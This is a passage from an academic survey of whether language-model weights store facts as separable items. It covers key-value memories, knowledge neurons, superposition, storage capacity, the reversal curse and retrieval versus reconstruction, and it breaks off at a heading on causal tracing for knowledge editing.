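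Egan also questions whether beliefs come and go one at a time. If Henry forgets that he unplugged the phone, he also forgets that he unplugged something. Similarly, if a model loses the information that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, it would be odd for it to keep, on the same basis, the information that the tower is in France. Encoding each fact separately might therefore be less like human belief than Ramsey and colleagues suppose.

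In *The Architectural Nonchalance of Commonsense Psychology*, Bogdan poses a dilemma for propositional modularity. If it is only the claim that some mechanism gives rise to beliefs, neural networks pose no threat to it. If it is the claim that the mechanism itself must contain discrete, meaningful parts, networks might refute it, but ordinary people never believed it. Bogdan adds that spontaneous thinking feels loose and disorganized, so if introspection were evidence about the mechanism, connectionism "would win hands down".

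Stich, who made the original argument with two co-authors, later came to doubt much of this debate. In his review, he says that philosophers cannot discover by reflection alone what ordinary people think about beliefs, and that he was among those who had tried. *Do True Believers Exist?* goes further, arguing that even if people turned out to be badly wrong about beliefs, it would not follow that there are none, because nothing settles how wrong a theory must be before its terms refer to nothing.

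Egan and Bogdan may well be right about belief, but their replies give less support to the claim that weights store facts. On their account, ordinary talk of belief makes no claim about the mechanism. Someone who says that a particular MLP layer stores the location of the Eiffel Tower is making such a claim, so it is reasonable to require that researchers be able to identify the encoding of that one fact and change it separately.

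## Where and how do language models store facts?

Researchers who say that an MLP layer stores the location of the Eiffel Tower usually think of the layer as a key-value memory, in which a vector that resembles a key retrieves the value paired with it.

### Reading a layer as a memory

The simplest kind of MLP layer has two matrices of weights, K and V. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, write it as

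FF(x) = f(x · Kᵀ) · V

Each row of K is a key, and the matching row of V is its value. The layer takes the inner product of the incoming vector x with every key, which gives high scores to the keys that x resembles. The fixed function f then removes the low scores. (A common choice for f, ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged.) The layer then multiplies each value by its key's remaining score and adds up the results. Each key and its value belong to one hidden unit, or neuron, and the unit's activation is the key's remaining score.

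*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives a fuller version of the formula, in which the layer adds a bias to each key's score (its inner product with x) before applying f. Suppose a layer has three keys with scores of 0.9, 0.5 and −0.2, and every bias is −0.6. The scores become 0.3, −0.1 and −0.8, and ReLU turns the two negative ones into 0, so the output is 0.3 times the first value. The partial match with the second key has no effect, whereas it would have caused crosstalk in a purely linear memory, like the matrix that stored the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum together.

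Most researchers credit this account to Geva and colleagues, but the basic idea is older. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) reports that the inventors of the transformer pointed out in 2017 that this part of the network could be read as a key-value memory. Geva and colleagues went further by examining what the keys and values of a trained model respond to.

*KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER* (Benz, Stöpler et al., 2026) distinguishes a per-neuron reading of "key" from a per-layer one. On the per-neuron reading, which Geva and colleagues use, the keys are rows of weights, so a layer with 4,096 hidden units has 4,096 keys. On the per-layer reading, the key is the whole list of hidden activations, and the matrix V maps each such list to a value, so there are infinitely many possible keys, all of them activations. The per-neuron reading would be harder for someone who doubts that weights encode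 knowledge, because it would mean that a layer holds a fixed list of separate items, like a calculator that looks up its answers in a table.

### What the keys respond to

Geva and colleagues studied a 16-layer language model trained on Wikipedia text. They sampled 160 of its 65,536 keys. For each one, they found the 25 training passages that gave it the highest scores, and asked graduate students to look for patterns that occurred in at least three of those passages.

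The students found at least one pattern for every key, with an average of 3.6 per key. Between 65% and 80% of the passages fit at least one pattern. In the lower layers, the patterns were mostly superficial, such as passages ending in the word "substitutes". In the upper layers, they more often concerned meaning. One key responded to passages about television shows, and another to passages that stop partway through a time range, such as "between 3 pm and 7".

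The researchers also converted each value into a ranking of possible next words and checked whether the top word was the one that followed the key's highest-scoring passage. In the first ten layers, the two almost never matched. In later layers, the match rate rose to about 3.5%, which is low but far above the 0.0004% expected from guessing.

In these results, individual hidden units mostly don't look like entries in a lookup table of facts. A key that responds to passages about television, for example, is not an entry about any particular show. The layer also usually blends hundreds of values instead of selecting one. A typical passage activated between 10% and 50% of the hidden units in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top word differed from the top word of every value in it.

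The patterns the students found are also only correlations. They show which passages activate a unit most strongly, but not what the model would do without that unit.

### Knowledge neurons

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) looked for the hidden units that affect a model's recall of particular facts. They used BERT, an earlier transformer that fills in blanks, and 27,738 facts, such as Dublin being the capital of Ireland. Each fact had several differently worded prompts with the answer left blank.

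Their method gives every hidden unit a score by raising its activation gradually from zero to its normal value a and adding up the resulting changes in P, the probability of the right answer:

score = a ∫₀¹ P′(ta) dt = P(a) − P(0)

The right-hand side follows from basic calculus. A unit's score is the amount of probability that the right answer would lose if the unit's activation were set to zero. Dai and colleagues kept the units that scored at least a fifth as high as the top unit on most of a fact's prompts, and called them knowledge neurons.

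"Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" reports an average of 4.13 knowledge neurons per fact. The number is small partly because the researchers adjusted one of the method's thresholds until the average was between two and five. Setting the activations of a fact's knowledge neurons to zero reduced the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling them raised it by 31%. Some reduction was to be expected, because the method selects neurons that lower that probability when their activations are set to zero.

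Other results are more informative. Pairs of facts about different relations, such as a capital and a birthplace, shared an average of 0.09 knowledge neurons, while pairs about the same relation shared 1.23. These neurons were also much more active on web texts that mentioned both the subject and the answer (with the answer hidden) than on texts that mentioned only the subject. When the researchers changed the value weights of about four of these neurons to favor a new answer, that answer became the model's first choice 34% of the time, but it never did when they made the same change to random neurons.

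This is causal evidence about weights as well as activations, because silencing a unit on every input has the same effect as deleting its row of V. It partly meets Rupert's requirement that a representation specifically guide behavior toward what it is about. But when a fact's knowledge neurons were silenced, the right answer kept about 70% of its probability on average, so much of what supports that answer must be elsewhere.

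Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied the same method to grammar. They used sentences in which "this", "that", "these" or "those" has to agree with a noun, as in "those horses". With this method, they found one unit for the singular words and another for the plural. The plural unit appeared for every noun paired with "these" or "those", and the singular unit appeared for 93% of the pairs with "this" and 75% with "that".

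Silencing the plural unit made plural words such as "several" less probable, but it did the same to "scattered", which often comes before a plural noun but doesn't require one (as in "scattered rioting"). The unit therefore seems to reflect which words tend to occur together rather than a rule of grammar. Silencing the units also changed at most 5.2% of the model's choices between a right and a wrong form. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite tests by Yao and colleagues in which edits based on knowledge neurons succeeded between 1.66% and 47.86% of the time, depending on the model and the set of facts. Niu and colleagues conclude that MLP layers store "token expression patterns" and not knowledge.

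A memory could contain both facts and grammar, so finding both with one method doesn't show that the layers store no facts. The weak effects are a better objection, but only to the claim that a few units hold a whole fact, since we would expect weak effects if many units each contributed a little.

The result about "scattered" matters more for representation, because it fits the earlier suggestion that a model's content might concern texts instead of the world. The units for Dublin might represent only that the word "Dublin" tends to follow "the capital of Ireland is", rather than that Dublin is the capital. Silencing them would lower the probability of the right answer either way, so this kind of experiment can't show which of the two they represent.

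Whether such patterns are knowledge is a separate question. Niu and colleagues expect knowledge to stay consistent when someone uses a synonym or reverses a relation. That is a reasonable requirement for knowledge, but something can represent a fact without meeting it. For example, an index that lists "toothache" but not "tooth pain" still represents which page discusses toothache.

### More items than dimensions

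A model has to deal with more subjects than it has hidden units in a layer, which may be why single units respond to mixtures of subjects. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) explain in *Toy Models of Superposition* how a network can store more items than it has dimensions.

Part of the explanation is geometric. A space with n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but if the directions only need to be almost at right angles, the number that fit grows exponentially with n. In 1,024 dimensions, two random vectors of length 1 typically have an inner product with a magnitude of about 0.03, so even randomly chosen keys would interfere with one another very little.

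Small amounts of interference can still add up, so the scheme also needs sparsity, meaning that only a few items are present at any one time. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to pass five features through two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were usually present, a network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and ignored the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

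In an ideal pentagon, if one feature is present with strength 1, the inner products are 1 for that feature, 0.31 for each of its neighbors and −0.81 for the other two. Adding a bias of −0.31 and applying ReLU leaves only the feature that is present. But if two features that aren't neighbors are present together, their vectors add up to one that points at the feature between them. The network's output then indicates that absent feature and neither of the two that are present. The arrangement is therefore useful only if such features are rarely present together.

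Facts seem to be sparse in the same way as the features in the toy networks, since most sentences have nothing to do with the Eiffel Tower. However, Elhage and colleagues call it "very unclear" what carries over from their toy networks to real ones. Their experiments also concern features in activations. When the pentagon network indicates an absent feature, it makes something like an error, but the error is in an activation and not a weight. The experiments show how a network can keep many items usable in a small space, but not what the items mean, because the researchers decided that when they designed the inputs.

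### How many bits do the weights hold?

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured how much factual information a model can hold. They trained models on biographies of imaginary people, such as Anya Briar Forger, who was born on October 2, 1996 and majored in communications. They chose every birth date, birth city, university, major and employer at random, so that nobody could work out one from another. Apart from the name, each person's details amount to 47.6 bits of information.

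They didn't look for these bits in the weights. Instead, they recorded the probability that a trained model gave to the right details. A model that gives the right details a probability of 1 gets credit for all 47.6 bits. A model that spreads its probability evenly over every possible combination of details gets none. In general, the credit per person (again leaving out the name) is

log₂ S − log₂ (1/p)

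where S is the number of possible combinations and p is the probability, averaged in the appropriate way, that the model gives to the right one. Adding up the credit for everyone, including their names, and dividing by the number of parameters gives the capacity in bits per parameter.

When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the models' capacity peaked at slightly over 2 bits per parameter, for models with between one million and half a billion parameters. When each fact appeared 100 times, the peak was about 1 bit per parameter. If seven-eighths of the training text was junk, the capacity for facts that appeared 100 times fell by a factor of 20, but marking the useful text with a special token reduced the drop to a factor of two.

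Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, found a higher figure by training models on strings of random tokens. Each string had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits. They measured how much a model had memorized by how many bits it saved in encoding all the strings. As they added strings, this amount rose and then leveled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each weight with 32 bits instead of 16 increased the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

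Allen-Zhu and Li obtained the lower estimate, 2 bits, from the probabilities of ordinary 16-bit models, although Morris and colleagues attribute it to quantization, which means storing the weights less precisely. When Allen-Zhu and Li later reduced the weights to 8 bits, the capacity stayed the same, and with 4-bit weights it fell to 0.7 bits.

The gap probably has more to do with what each team counted. Allen-Zhu and Li counted only names and personal details, although their models also had to learn the surrounding sentences, while Morris and colleagues counted every token. Morris and colleagues also repeated each string in the same order throughout training, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies presented the same details in varied sentences and orders. Both figures are better read as results of ordinary training in one setting than as a fixed limit on what a weight can hold.

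Models trained on real text show a similar dependence on size. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026; a different Li) tested 93 models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, on questions of increasing obscurity, such as the year a little-known institution was founded. The share of correct answers rose steadily with the logarithm of the parameter count, which accounted for 91% of the variation. Newer models did not do noticeably better than older ones of the same size, even though they have improved greatly at reasoning.

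Li explains this by saying that arbitrary facts can't be compressed. Someone who knows only that an institution was founded between 1500 and 2025 still needs about nine bits of information to specify the year, and reasoning can't supply them. For models that send each token through only some of their weights, the total number of weights predicted factual knowledge better than the number used for each token. This fits the idea that facts take up room in the weights.

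It is less clear that facts have to be stored in MLP layers. When Allen-Zhu and Li removed every MLP layer from their models, the storage capacity per parameter hardly changed for facts that had appeared 1,000 times in training. For facts that had appeared 100 times, it fell by a factor of more than 1.5. Attention layers can evidently store facts too, given enough training. An ordinary model might still store most of its facts in the MLP layers, depending on how training happens to distribute them.

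All these measurements support the causal claim that a model's answers about arbitrary facts depend on information that training left in its weights, and that the number of weights limits the amount of this information. They also support the earlier point that a trained weight carries information only relative to other ways training could have gone. Allen-Zhu and Li note that a capacity limit makes no sense for one fixed set of facts, because an engineer could build those facts into the network's design and leave nothing for the weights to store. Their proof therefore considers many possible sets of facts.

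A bit count measures the information that someone can recover from the model's behavior. A table with an entry for each person and a matrix that mixes everyone together would have the same bit count if they gave the same probabilities. Two bits per parameter also doesn't mean that any particular weight has two bits of its own. The measurements are evidence that the weights meet Yetman's condition that a state must carry information about what it represents, but they can't show on their own that the weights represent facts, because carrying information isn't enough for representation.

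The capacity figures are evidence against the idea that each fact has its own hidden units. Each hidden unit in Dai and colleagues' model has 1,536 weights in K and V. At 2 bits per weight, those weights can store about 3,000 bits, while a birth date in the imaginary biographies takes about 16. A layer that reserved a unit for every birth date would use less than 1% of its capacity.

### Building a layer that stores facts

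How could a layer come close to using all its capacity? Garcia and colleagues answer by building one without training it. Their layer is of the gated kind, with matrices A, G and B. They fill A and G with random numbers. For each question k, the layer then has the hidden activations

φ(k) = (Ak) ⊙ (Gk)

They compute B by multiplying each answer v by the hidden activations for its question and adding the results:

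B = v₁φ(k₁)ᵀ + v₂φ(k₂)ᵀ + …

This is the same method used to build the two-fact matrix, applied to hidden activations instead of raw inputs. Such a sum is called a Hebbian memory, a name from older theories of learning. The step with random numbers helps because the similarity between two questions' hidden activations is roughly proportional to the square of the similarity between the questions themselves. For example, two questions with an inner product of 0.1 interfere as if it were 0.01.

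The central proof concerns the margin, the amount by which the right answer outscores a wrong one. If the questions and answers are spread evenly in all directions, the smallest margin is at least

1 − C √(F log F / (md))

where F is the number of facts, m is the number of hidden units, d is the length of the vectors and C is a constant. The 1 comes from the fact itself, and the term subtracted from it is crosstalk. The margin stays above zero if md, which is proportional to the number of weights, grows in step with F log F. No design could do better than this growth rate. Specifying one of F possible answers to each of F questions takes F log₂ F bits, and each weight can hold only a limited number of them.

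Layers trained in the ordinary way still need fewer parameters to store the same number of facts. The researchers' best construction, which fits A and G to the data instead of choosing them at random, needs 6 to 10 times as many parameters as a trained layer on its own, and up to 3 times as many inside a one-layer transformer. In the transformer, the margin also has to be well above zero, because the attention layer slightly distorts each question it passes on. So the construction proves that an MLP layer can store facts at the best possible growth rate, but not that trained layers store them in the same way.

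In the simple version with random numbers, training never tuned A and G to any fact, so no hidden unit stands for the Eiffel Tower or for Paris. Yet the layer stores every fact, and only the weights in B differ from one set of facts to another. Failing to find meaningful neurons is therefore no evidence that a layer has no separable facts. This layer fits the per-layer reading of keys and values but not the per-neuron reading.

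Garcia and colleagues also prove that any MLP layer can be rewritten exactly as a Hebbian memory, after an adjustment for similarities among its hidden activations. The proof works for any sufficiently varied set of inputs, so we could feed a layer nonsense, record its outputs, and rebuild the layer from those pairs just as well. The theorem therefore doesn't show that every trained layer is a store of separate facts. We also can't use it to determine which pairs, if any, are the layer's own stored facts, so the problem of the many possible lists remains.

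### Splitting weights into parts

If many lists of items add up to the same weights, researchers need a principled way to choose among them. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, propose one called attribution-based parameter decomposition. It treats all of a network's weights as one very long vector and looks for components that add up to it. The method adjusts the components to satisfy three demands:

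- they must sum to the original weights
- as few of them as possible should be needed to reproduce the network's output on any given input
- each component should be simple, in the sense that it involves few directions and few layers

The method decides which components are needed for an input by estimating how much each one contributes to the output. It then runs the network with only the top contributors and adjusts them until the output matches the original.

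Braun and colleagues illustrate the aim with a network that stores the fact that the sky is blue. They expect a single component of the weights to implement this knowledge, even if many neurons in several layers are involved. Removing that component should change the output when the network uses the fact, and only then. If so, the question of which features of a network encode a particular proposition, which Ramsey, Stich and Garon called senseless, would have a clear meaning.

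The sky example is only an illustration. The researchers tested the method on three small networks in which they already knew what the parts should be. In the toy model of superposition, the method recovered a separate component for each feature. It also separated the functions in a network that computes more functions than it has neurons, and in one where a function spans more than one layer. None of these components corresponds to a fact about the world, and the researchers say that applying the method to larger models remains challenging.

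Even in a network that does store facts, the method may not recover the parts that were added to store them. In the two-fact matrix, removing the product for the Colosseum slightly changes the output for the Eiffel Tower, because it also removes the crosstalk. A component for the Colosseum that passed the removal test exactly would leave that output unchanged, so it couldn't be the product that was originally added. When keys overlap, then, the parts added to the weights differ from the parts that work independently in the finished network. Two people could then disagree about which part of the weights represents the fact if one thinks that a state's content depends on its history and the other thinks it depends on the state's present role.

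A component that passed the removal test for the sky's color would be functionally discrete, as Ramsey, Stich and Garon require of beliefs. Finding one in a language model would be strong evidence against the claim that shared weights rule out separate items. The component would be a separate cause of certain answers, but we would need evidence about how the rest of the model uses its output to interpret it as the belief or the information that the sky is blue, rather than only as the cause of the word "blue" in certain contexts.

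## Is recalling a fact a matter of retrieval or of reconstruction?

People usually describe a model's recall of a fact as retrieval, in which a system finds a stored item and copies it out. In reconstruction, a system works out an answer from the traces of many items, none of which has to match the answer. If recall is reconstruction, a model could answer every question about the Eiffel Tower correctly without storing the tower's location as a separate item. This can seem to support the view that weights give a model only dispositions.

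### Memory as inference

Connectionists favored reconstruction from early on. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, in *Distributed Representations* (1986), point out that people can recall something from a partial description, even one that is partly wrong. For example, many people can quickly think of someone who is an actor, intelligent and a politician. A conventional computer stores each item at an address and needs that address to fetch it. In a network, the description activates some of the units, which affect the others through the weights until the whole pattern is active. Patterns that are not active "do not exist anywhere", and the network re-creates them when they are needed.

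Hinton and colleagues compare each weight to a small rule of inference, such as "if something has one feature, it probably has another." The network settles on a pattern that violates these rules less than any similar pattern would. Storing an item means adjusting the rules so that its pattern becomes stable. But a pattern can also become stable as a side effect of storing several others, and the network then "recalls" something that never happened. Hinton and colleagues conclude that remembering something and plausibly reconstructing it are not sharply different. A true memory differs from a false one in how it came about, and the person remembering may be unable to tell them apart.

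A simulation in McClelland and Rumelhart (1985), *Distributed Memory and the Representation of General and Specific Information*, illustrates this. The network had 24 units, eight for a dog's name and 16 for its appearance. They call the changes that one experience makes to the weights a memory trace, and the traces of all experiences add up in the same weights. They imagined a boy who knows two dogs, Rover and Fido, and also sees dogs in the park that his father just calls "dog". A random pattern of +1s and −1s stood for the typical dog's appearance. Rover and Fido were fixed distortions of this pattern. Each dog in the park was a new distortion, in which every element had a 20% chance of flipping sign.

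After 50 rounds of training, the name "Rover" brought back Rover's appearance, although it differed from the typical dog's in only one element. "Fido" brought back Fido's. The name "dog" brought back the typical dog, which few if any of the dogs in the park had matched exactly. (Each had about a 3% chance of doing so.)

The network recalled Rover and the typical dog in the same way, although the first looks like retrieval and the second like reconstruction. The matrix that stored two landmarks suggests why, since each stored value contributes to the output to the extent that its key matches the cue. When many keys match partly, the output is a blend of their values. Retrieval is then the special case in which only one key matches and the output is its value, unchanged.

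### What a trace has to carry

Philosophers have had a similar debate about human memory. In "Remembering" (1966), C. B. Martin and Max Deutscher imagine a painter who believes he has invented the scene he paints, but his parents recognize it as a farm he saw as a child. Martin and Deutscher count this as remembering because the experience left a trace that now shapes the painting. They would not count it if he had produced the same picture by luck. They also think the trace must share some of the structure of the experience, much as a record's groove shares the structure of the music.

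John Sutton's *Philosophy and Memory Traces* (1998) defends the view that memory traces are superposed, as in connectionist networks. On this view, remembering can depend causally on a past event and still be reconstructive. Sarah Robins has objected that if all traces blend together, it is hard to see how any of them preserves the content of one particular event. Markus Werning answers that a trace can link a memory to an event without carrying any content. Kourken Michaelian argues that remembering an event doesn't require any trace of it.

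These philosophers mainly discuss memory of events in a person's own life, and knowing where the Eiffel Tower is does not involve remembering an event. But their debate separates two questions that are easy to confuse when discussing weights. One is whether past training causes the answer, and the other is whether the changes training made to the weights have the answer as their content. Blending several facts in one matrix doesn't by itself settle the second question, since one can still subtract a single fact exactly.

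### Three stages of recall in a transformer

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied how GPT-2 and GPT-J complete prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", where the answer is "Apple". Both models are autoregressive, meaning they predict text from left to right. For each model, the researchers used about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly.

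In the first stage, early MLP layers add information about the subject to the vector at the last token of its name. When the researchers converted these vectors into rankings of words, the top words for Iron Man included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". In the upper layers, nearly half of a subject's top 50 words also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about that subject. Canceling the output of early MLP layers reduced this share by about 88% on average in GPT-2, while canceling attention layers reduced it by less than 30%.

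Next, information about the relation ("is owned by") reaches the last position in the prompt, where the model makes its prediction. Attention layers then extract the right attribute from the subject's vector. The researchers worked out this order by preventing the last position from drawing on other positions, a few layers at a time. Blocking the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking the rest of the prompt in earlier layers lowered it by 35% to 45%.

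The extraction does more than copy the answer from the subject's vector, because just before it, the right answer ranked on average about 1,000th among the words that vector favored. In GPT-2, the final answer was the top word in the output of at least one attention layer for 68.2% of the prompts, but in the output of an MLP layer for only 31.3%. In 30.2% of GPT-2's extractions, the weights of some attention head (one of several parallel parts of an attention layer) themselves linked the subject to the answer. The roles of these layers also vary between models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way? (2025)* reports that in Qwen-based models, factual associations are concentrated more in attention than in MLP layers.

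These stages don't resemble using a question to look up one stored proposition. In "The Eiffel Tower is in", the subject comes first, so its vector cannot contain anything from the words that follow. The early layers therefore gather many things associated with the tower without any information about the question. Still, each association might come from its own look-up, so Geva and colleagues' results are compatible with retrieval of something smaller than a proposition.

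### Partial answers that add up

The last step involves several contributions at once. In *Summing Up the Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) gave 106 prompts covering ten relations to the model Pythia-2.8b and measured how much each part of the network directly raised the score of each possible answer.

When a model completes "The Colosseum is in the country of", some attention heads draw on the subject and raise the scores of words such as "Italy" and "Rome". Others draw on the relation and raise the scores of many countries, whatever the subject is. Mixed heads do both, and the MLP layers at the last position mostly raise the scores of countries in general. "Italy" gets the highest score because all of these components raise it.

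Separate contributions can add up to the right answer even when none of them singles it out. Suppose a model is asked which country the Eiffel Tower is in. The subject, "Eiffel Tower", adds 3 points each to "Paris" and "France", and the relation, "is in the country of", adds 2 points each to "France", "Belgium" and "China". "France" then wins with 5 points.

Across all prompts, subject heads supplied 18% of the right answer's score, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and MLP layers 30%, excluding a few parts that lowered the score. Removing the direct contribution of any one group increased the model's error measure for all eight relations in that test, by 11% to 714%. The subject heads also raise the scores of irrelevant answers. For example, one promotes "basketball" after "Michael Jordan is from the country of".

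The study is small, and Chughtai and colleagues say that the boundaries between their types of head are somewhat arbitrary. But the process they describe is much like recalling the intelligent actor who is a politician, where several weak constraints together pick out one answer. It also includes something close to look-up, since a head that turns the Colosseum's vector into "Italy" links one subject to its answer. The balance between combining constraints and look-up probably varies from fact to fact. For Marie Curie's birthday, the relation can do little more than favor dates, so the particular date has to come almost entirely from the link with her name.

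### Facts that run in one direction

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *The Reversal Curse* that models can often answer questions about only one of the two people in a fact such as "Mary Lee Pfeiffer is Tom Cruise's mother." One might expect a model that stored this proposition to answer questions about either person. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts, such as that Daphne Barrington directed a film called *A Journey Through Time*, wording each fact 30 ways. The largest model could supply the name from the description 96.7% of the time when the training sentences put the description first, but never when they put the name first. After name-first training, the right name was no more probable than a random one from the same set.

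In 2023, GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. Models can easily reverse a fact like this when it is in the prompt. Newer models may do much better with famous people. A model that writes out its reasoning can also work around the problem by listing likely celebrities and recalling each one's parents.

The reversal curse is good evidence that ordinary training doesn't leave a proposition in the weights that the model can use like a sentence in its prompt. But it isn't evidence for reconstruction, since retrieval can also work in only one direction. Looking up a number in a paper phone book is retrieval, yet the book is little help for finding a name from a number. Chughtai and colleagues likewise describe facts as "asymmetric look up tables", in which training on one direction has no effect on the other.

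The simplest key-value memory has the same asymmetry. The matrix W = vkᵀ turns the key k into the value v. If the input is v, the output is only a multiple of v. But someone with access to the weights could recover k by multiplying v by the transposed matrix, kvᵀ. The weights therefore contain the information needed to answer the reverse question, but the network cannot use it.

Some apparent failures of recall are correct answers. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse (2026)* points out that swapping the two halves of a statement does not always produce a valid inverse. "What is in Paris?" has thousands of correct answers, so the reply "the Louvre" isn't evidence that a model lacks information about the Eiffel Tower.

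Researchers have found several ways to reduce the problem. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text both forward and backward, keeping names intact. The models became much better at reversals, but the training could simply have taught them a second set of associations.

The result in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is harder to explain in that way. Ma and colleagues added sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice" to the training text. These sentences contain no information about who is married to whom, yet a model with a billion parameters scored up to 50% on reversed questions, compared with almost zero before. Ma and colleagues also prove that the method works in a one-layer transformer. Roughly, training that links each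 name to itself, combined with the tendency of gradient descent to find simple weights, also strengthens the link from Bob back to Alice. The proof assumes that the model already treats "wife" as the exact opposite of "husband", so the effect depends partly on structure from earlier training. Since no training sentence states the reverse fact, this is a very clear case of reconstruction.

Other fixes seem to create a second entry. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) studied models that learn by filling in hidden words. Across three tests, BERT-style models of this kind answered 60% to 100% of reversed questions correctly. When the researchers never hid the name that the reversed question asked for during training, accuracy fell to 0% in all three tests, so the models needed practice in predicting that name.

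Coda-Forno and colleagues then compared activations inside the MLP layers. The activations for a fact and its reverse stayed far apart. Given the change in activations from one fact to another, a simple classifier could not reliably tell whether the second fact was the reverse of the first. The researchers take this as a sign that the model stores a fact and its reverse as separate entries, though their classifier would have missed a more complicated connection.

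### Facts that a model can recite but not report

Whether a model can recall a fact can also depend on the wording in which it learned the fact. Before Allen-Zhu and Li used imaginary biographies to measure how much models can store, they used them to study whether models can answer questions about what they store. They trained models on biographies of 100,000 people, trained them further on questions and answers about half of these people, and then asked the same kinds of questions about the other half.

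In Allen-Zhu and Li's follow-up paper, models trained on one biography per person, with its six sentences in a fixed order, could recite the biographies accurately but answered 9.7% of the questions correctly. Making these models larger or training them for longer did not help. Models trained on five biographies per person, with different wordings and shuffled sentences, answered over 96.6% correctly.

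Simple classifiers trained on the models' activations suggested an explanation. When a model had been trained on varied biographies of each person, the classifiers could read nearly all of a person's details from the activations at that person's name, but when it had seen only one biography per person, the details also depended on other words in the text. A question includes the name but not the rest of the biography, so it lacks the cue that the single-biography model learned to respond to.

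A model's ability to recall details about one person also depends on its training data about other people. When Allen-Zhu and Li included several versions of the biographies of only some people, whom they called celebrities, accuracy rose significantly for the others too, although each of the others still had just one biography. Training evidently stored the others' details in a more usable way, which fits poorly with the idea that it stores each sentence separately.

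*How do language models learn facts?* (2025) still treats varied wording in the training data as crucial for acquiring knowledge rather than memorizing text. Current models probably memorize text without acquiring the knowledge only when the facts are obscure, because the web describes famous subjects like the Eiffel Tower in many different ways.

The models that can only recite are good candidates for having a mere disposition. They resemble someone who learned a song in a foreign language by ear and can sing the line with a date in it, but cannot say what the date is. Their weights carry information about each person, so this is another case in which carrying information is not enough for knowledge.

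### Recall without left-to-right prediction

Most of these findings come from models that predict text from left to right, so some features of recall might result from that design. Masked diffusion language models are a useful comparison because they fill in hidden tokens anywhere in a text, and each token's vector can draw on the words on both sides. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (Guo, Mao and Guo, October 2026) traces recall in two such models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B.

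Researchers hid both the subject and the answer, then restored selected activations and measured how much of the answer's lost probability returned. In LLaDA-8B, restoring the first attention layer and the next eight MLP layers at the subject's position recovered about 94% of the lost probability. The first attention layer mainly mixes the words of the relation into the subject's vector. When the researchers restricted the subject's attention in that layer to those words, 84% of the layer's effect remained.

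In these models, the early MLP layers therefore receive the subject and the relation already combined. Gathering many associations first and selecting one later appears to result from left-to-right prediction. Both kinds of model depend on early MLP layers, so left-to-right prediction does not explain that dependence. The combined vector also changes with the wording, so "is located in" and "stands in" produce different keys for the same fact about the tower.

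Storage also remains one-way. If the answer is visible and the subject is hidden, the same process runs from the answer to the subject. But when Guo and colleagues edited a fact only in the forward direction, the models' answers to reversed questions hardly changed. Reading in both directions lets a model learn the reverse fact, but a single entry still doesn't serve both directions.

### Does reconstruction leave only dispositions?

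Even if a network reconstructs a fact each time, and nothing in it has that fact as its content beforehand, it does not follow that the network has only a disposition to produce the answer, as a skeptic might argue. The network could reconstruct the fact from parts that have other content. A historian may work out the date of a battle from a letter, a tax record and a soldier's diary, none of which states the date. The historian could not reach the answer without the content of those documents.

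Retrieval does not guarantee representational content either. A vending machine delivers exactly the item someone placed behind a button, but the coil holding a chocolate bar does not represent chocolate. Similarly, if a layer returned one stored vector for each question, that would not settle whether its weights represented anything or simply released the right vector.

In a transformer, activations are again the clearest candidates for the contents involved in reconstruction, such as a subject vector from which later layers can extract "Paris". The case that weights have content is weaker than the case for the historian's documents, because the historian reads the documents and nothing in the network reads the weights. If weights do have content, the findings about recall suggest that it is more likely to be a set of one-way associations than a whole proposition that the model can recall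 starting from any of its parts. Some of these associations would run from the tower to Paris, and others from "in the country of" to countries in general.

Reconstruction also affects what we can infer from errors. Suppose a layer has stored many people's birth dates accurately, and someone asks about an unknown person whose name resembles several stored names. Crosstalk may produce a definite but false date. This error wouldn't show that any weights misrepresent anything.

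Correct answers can likewise mislead us about whether a network remembers a fact. Hinton and colleagues describe a network that learns that chimpanzees like onions and, because its patterns for chimpanzees and gorillas are similar, becomes more likely to answer that gorillas do too. If gorillas do like onions, the answer is correct even though the network has stored nothing about gorillas and onions. By Martin and Deutscher's standard, the network has not remembered that fact.

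## What does editing a fact in the weights show?

If a language model's weights hold the Eiffel Tower's location as a separate item, someone should be able to change that item without changing the rest of what the model knows. Researchers call this knowledge editing. Most later work builds on the method Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They first looked for where a model recalls a fact, then rewrote the weights there.

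### Causal tracing

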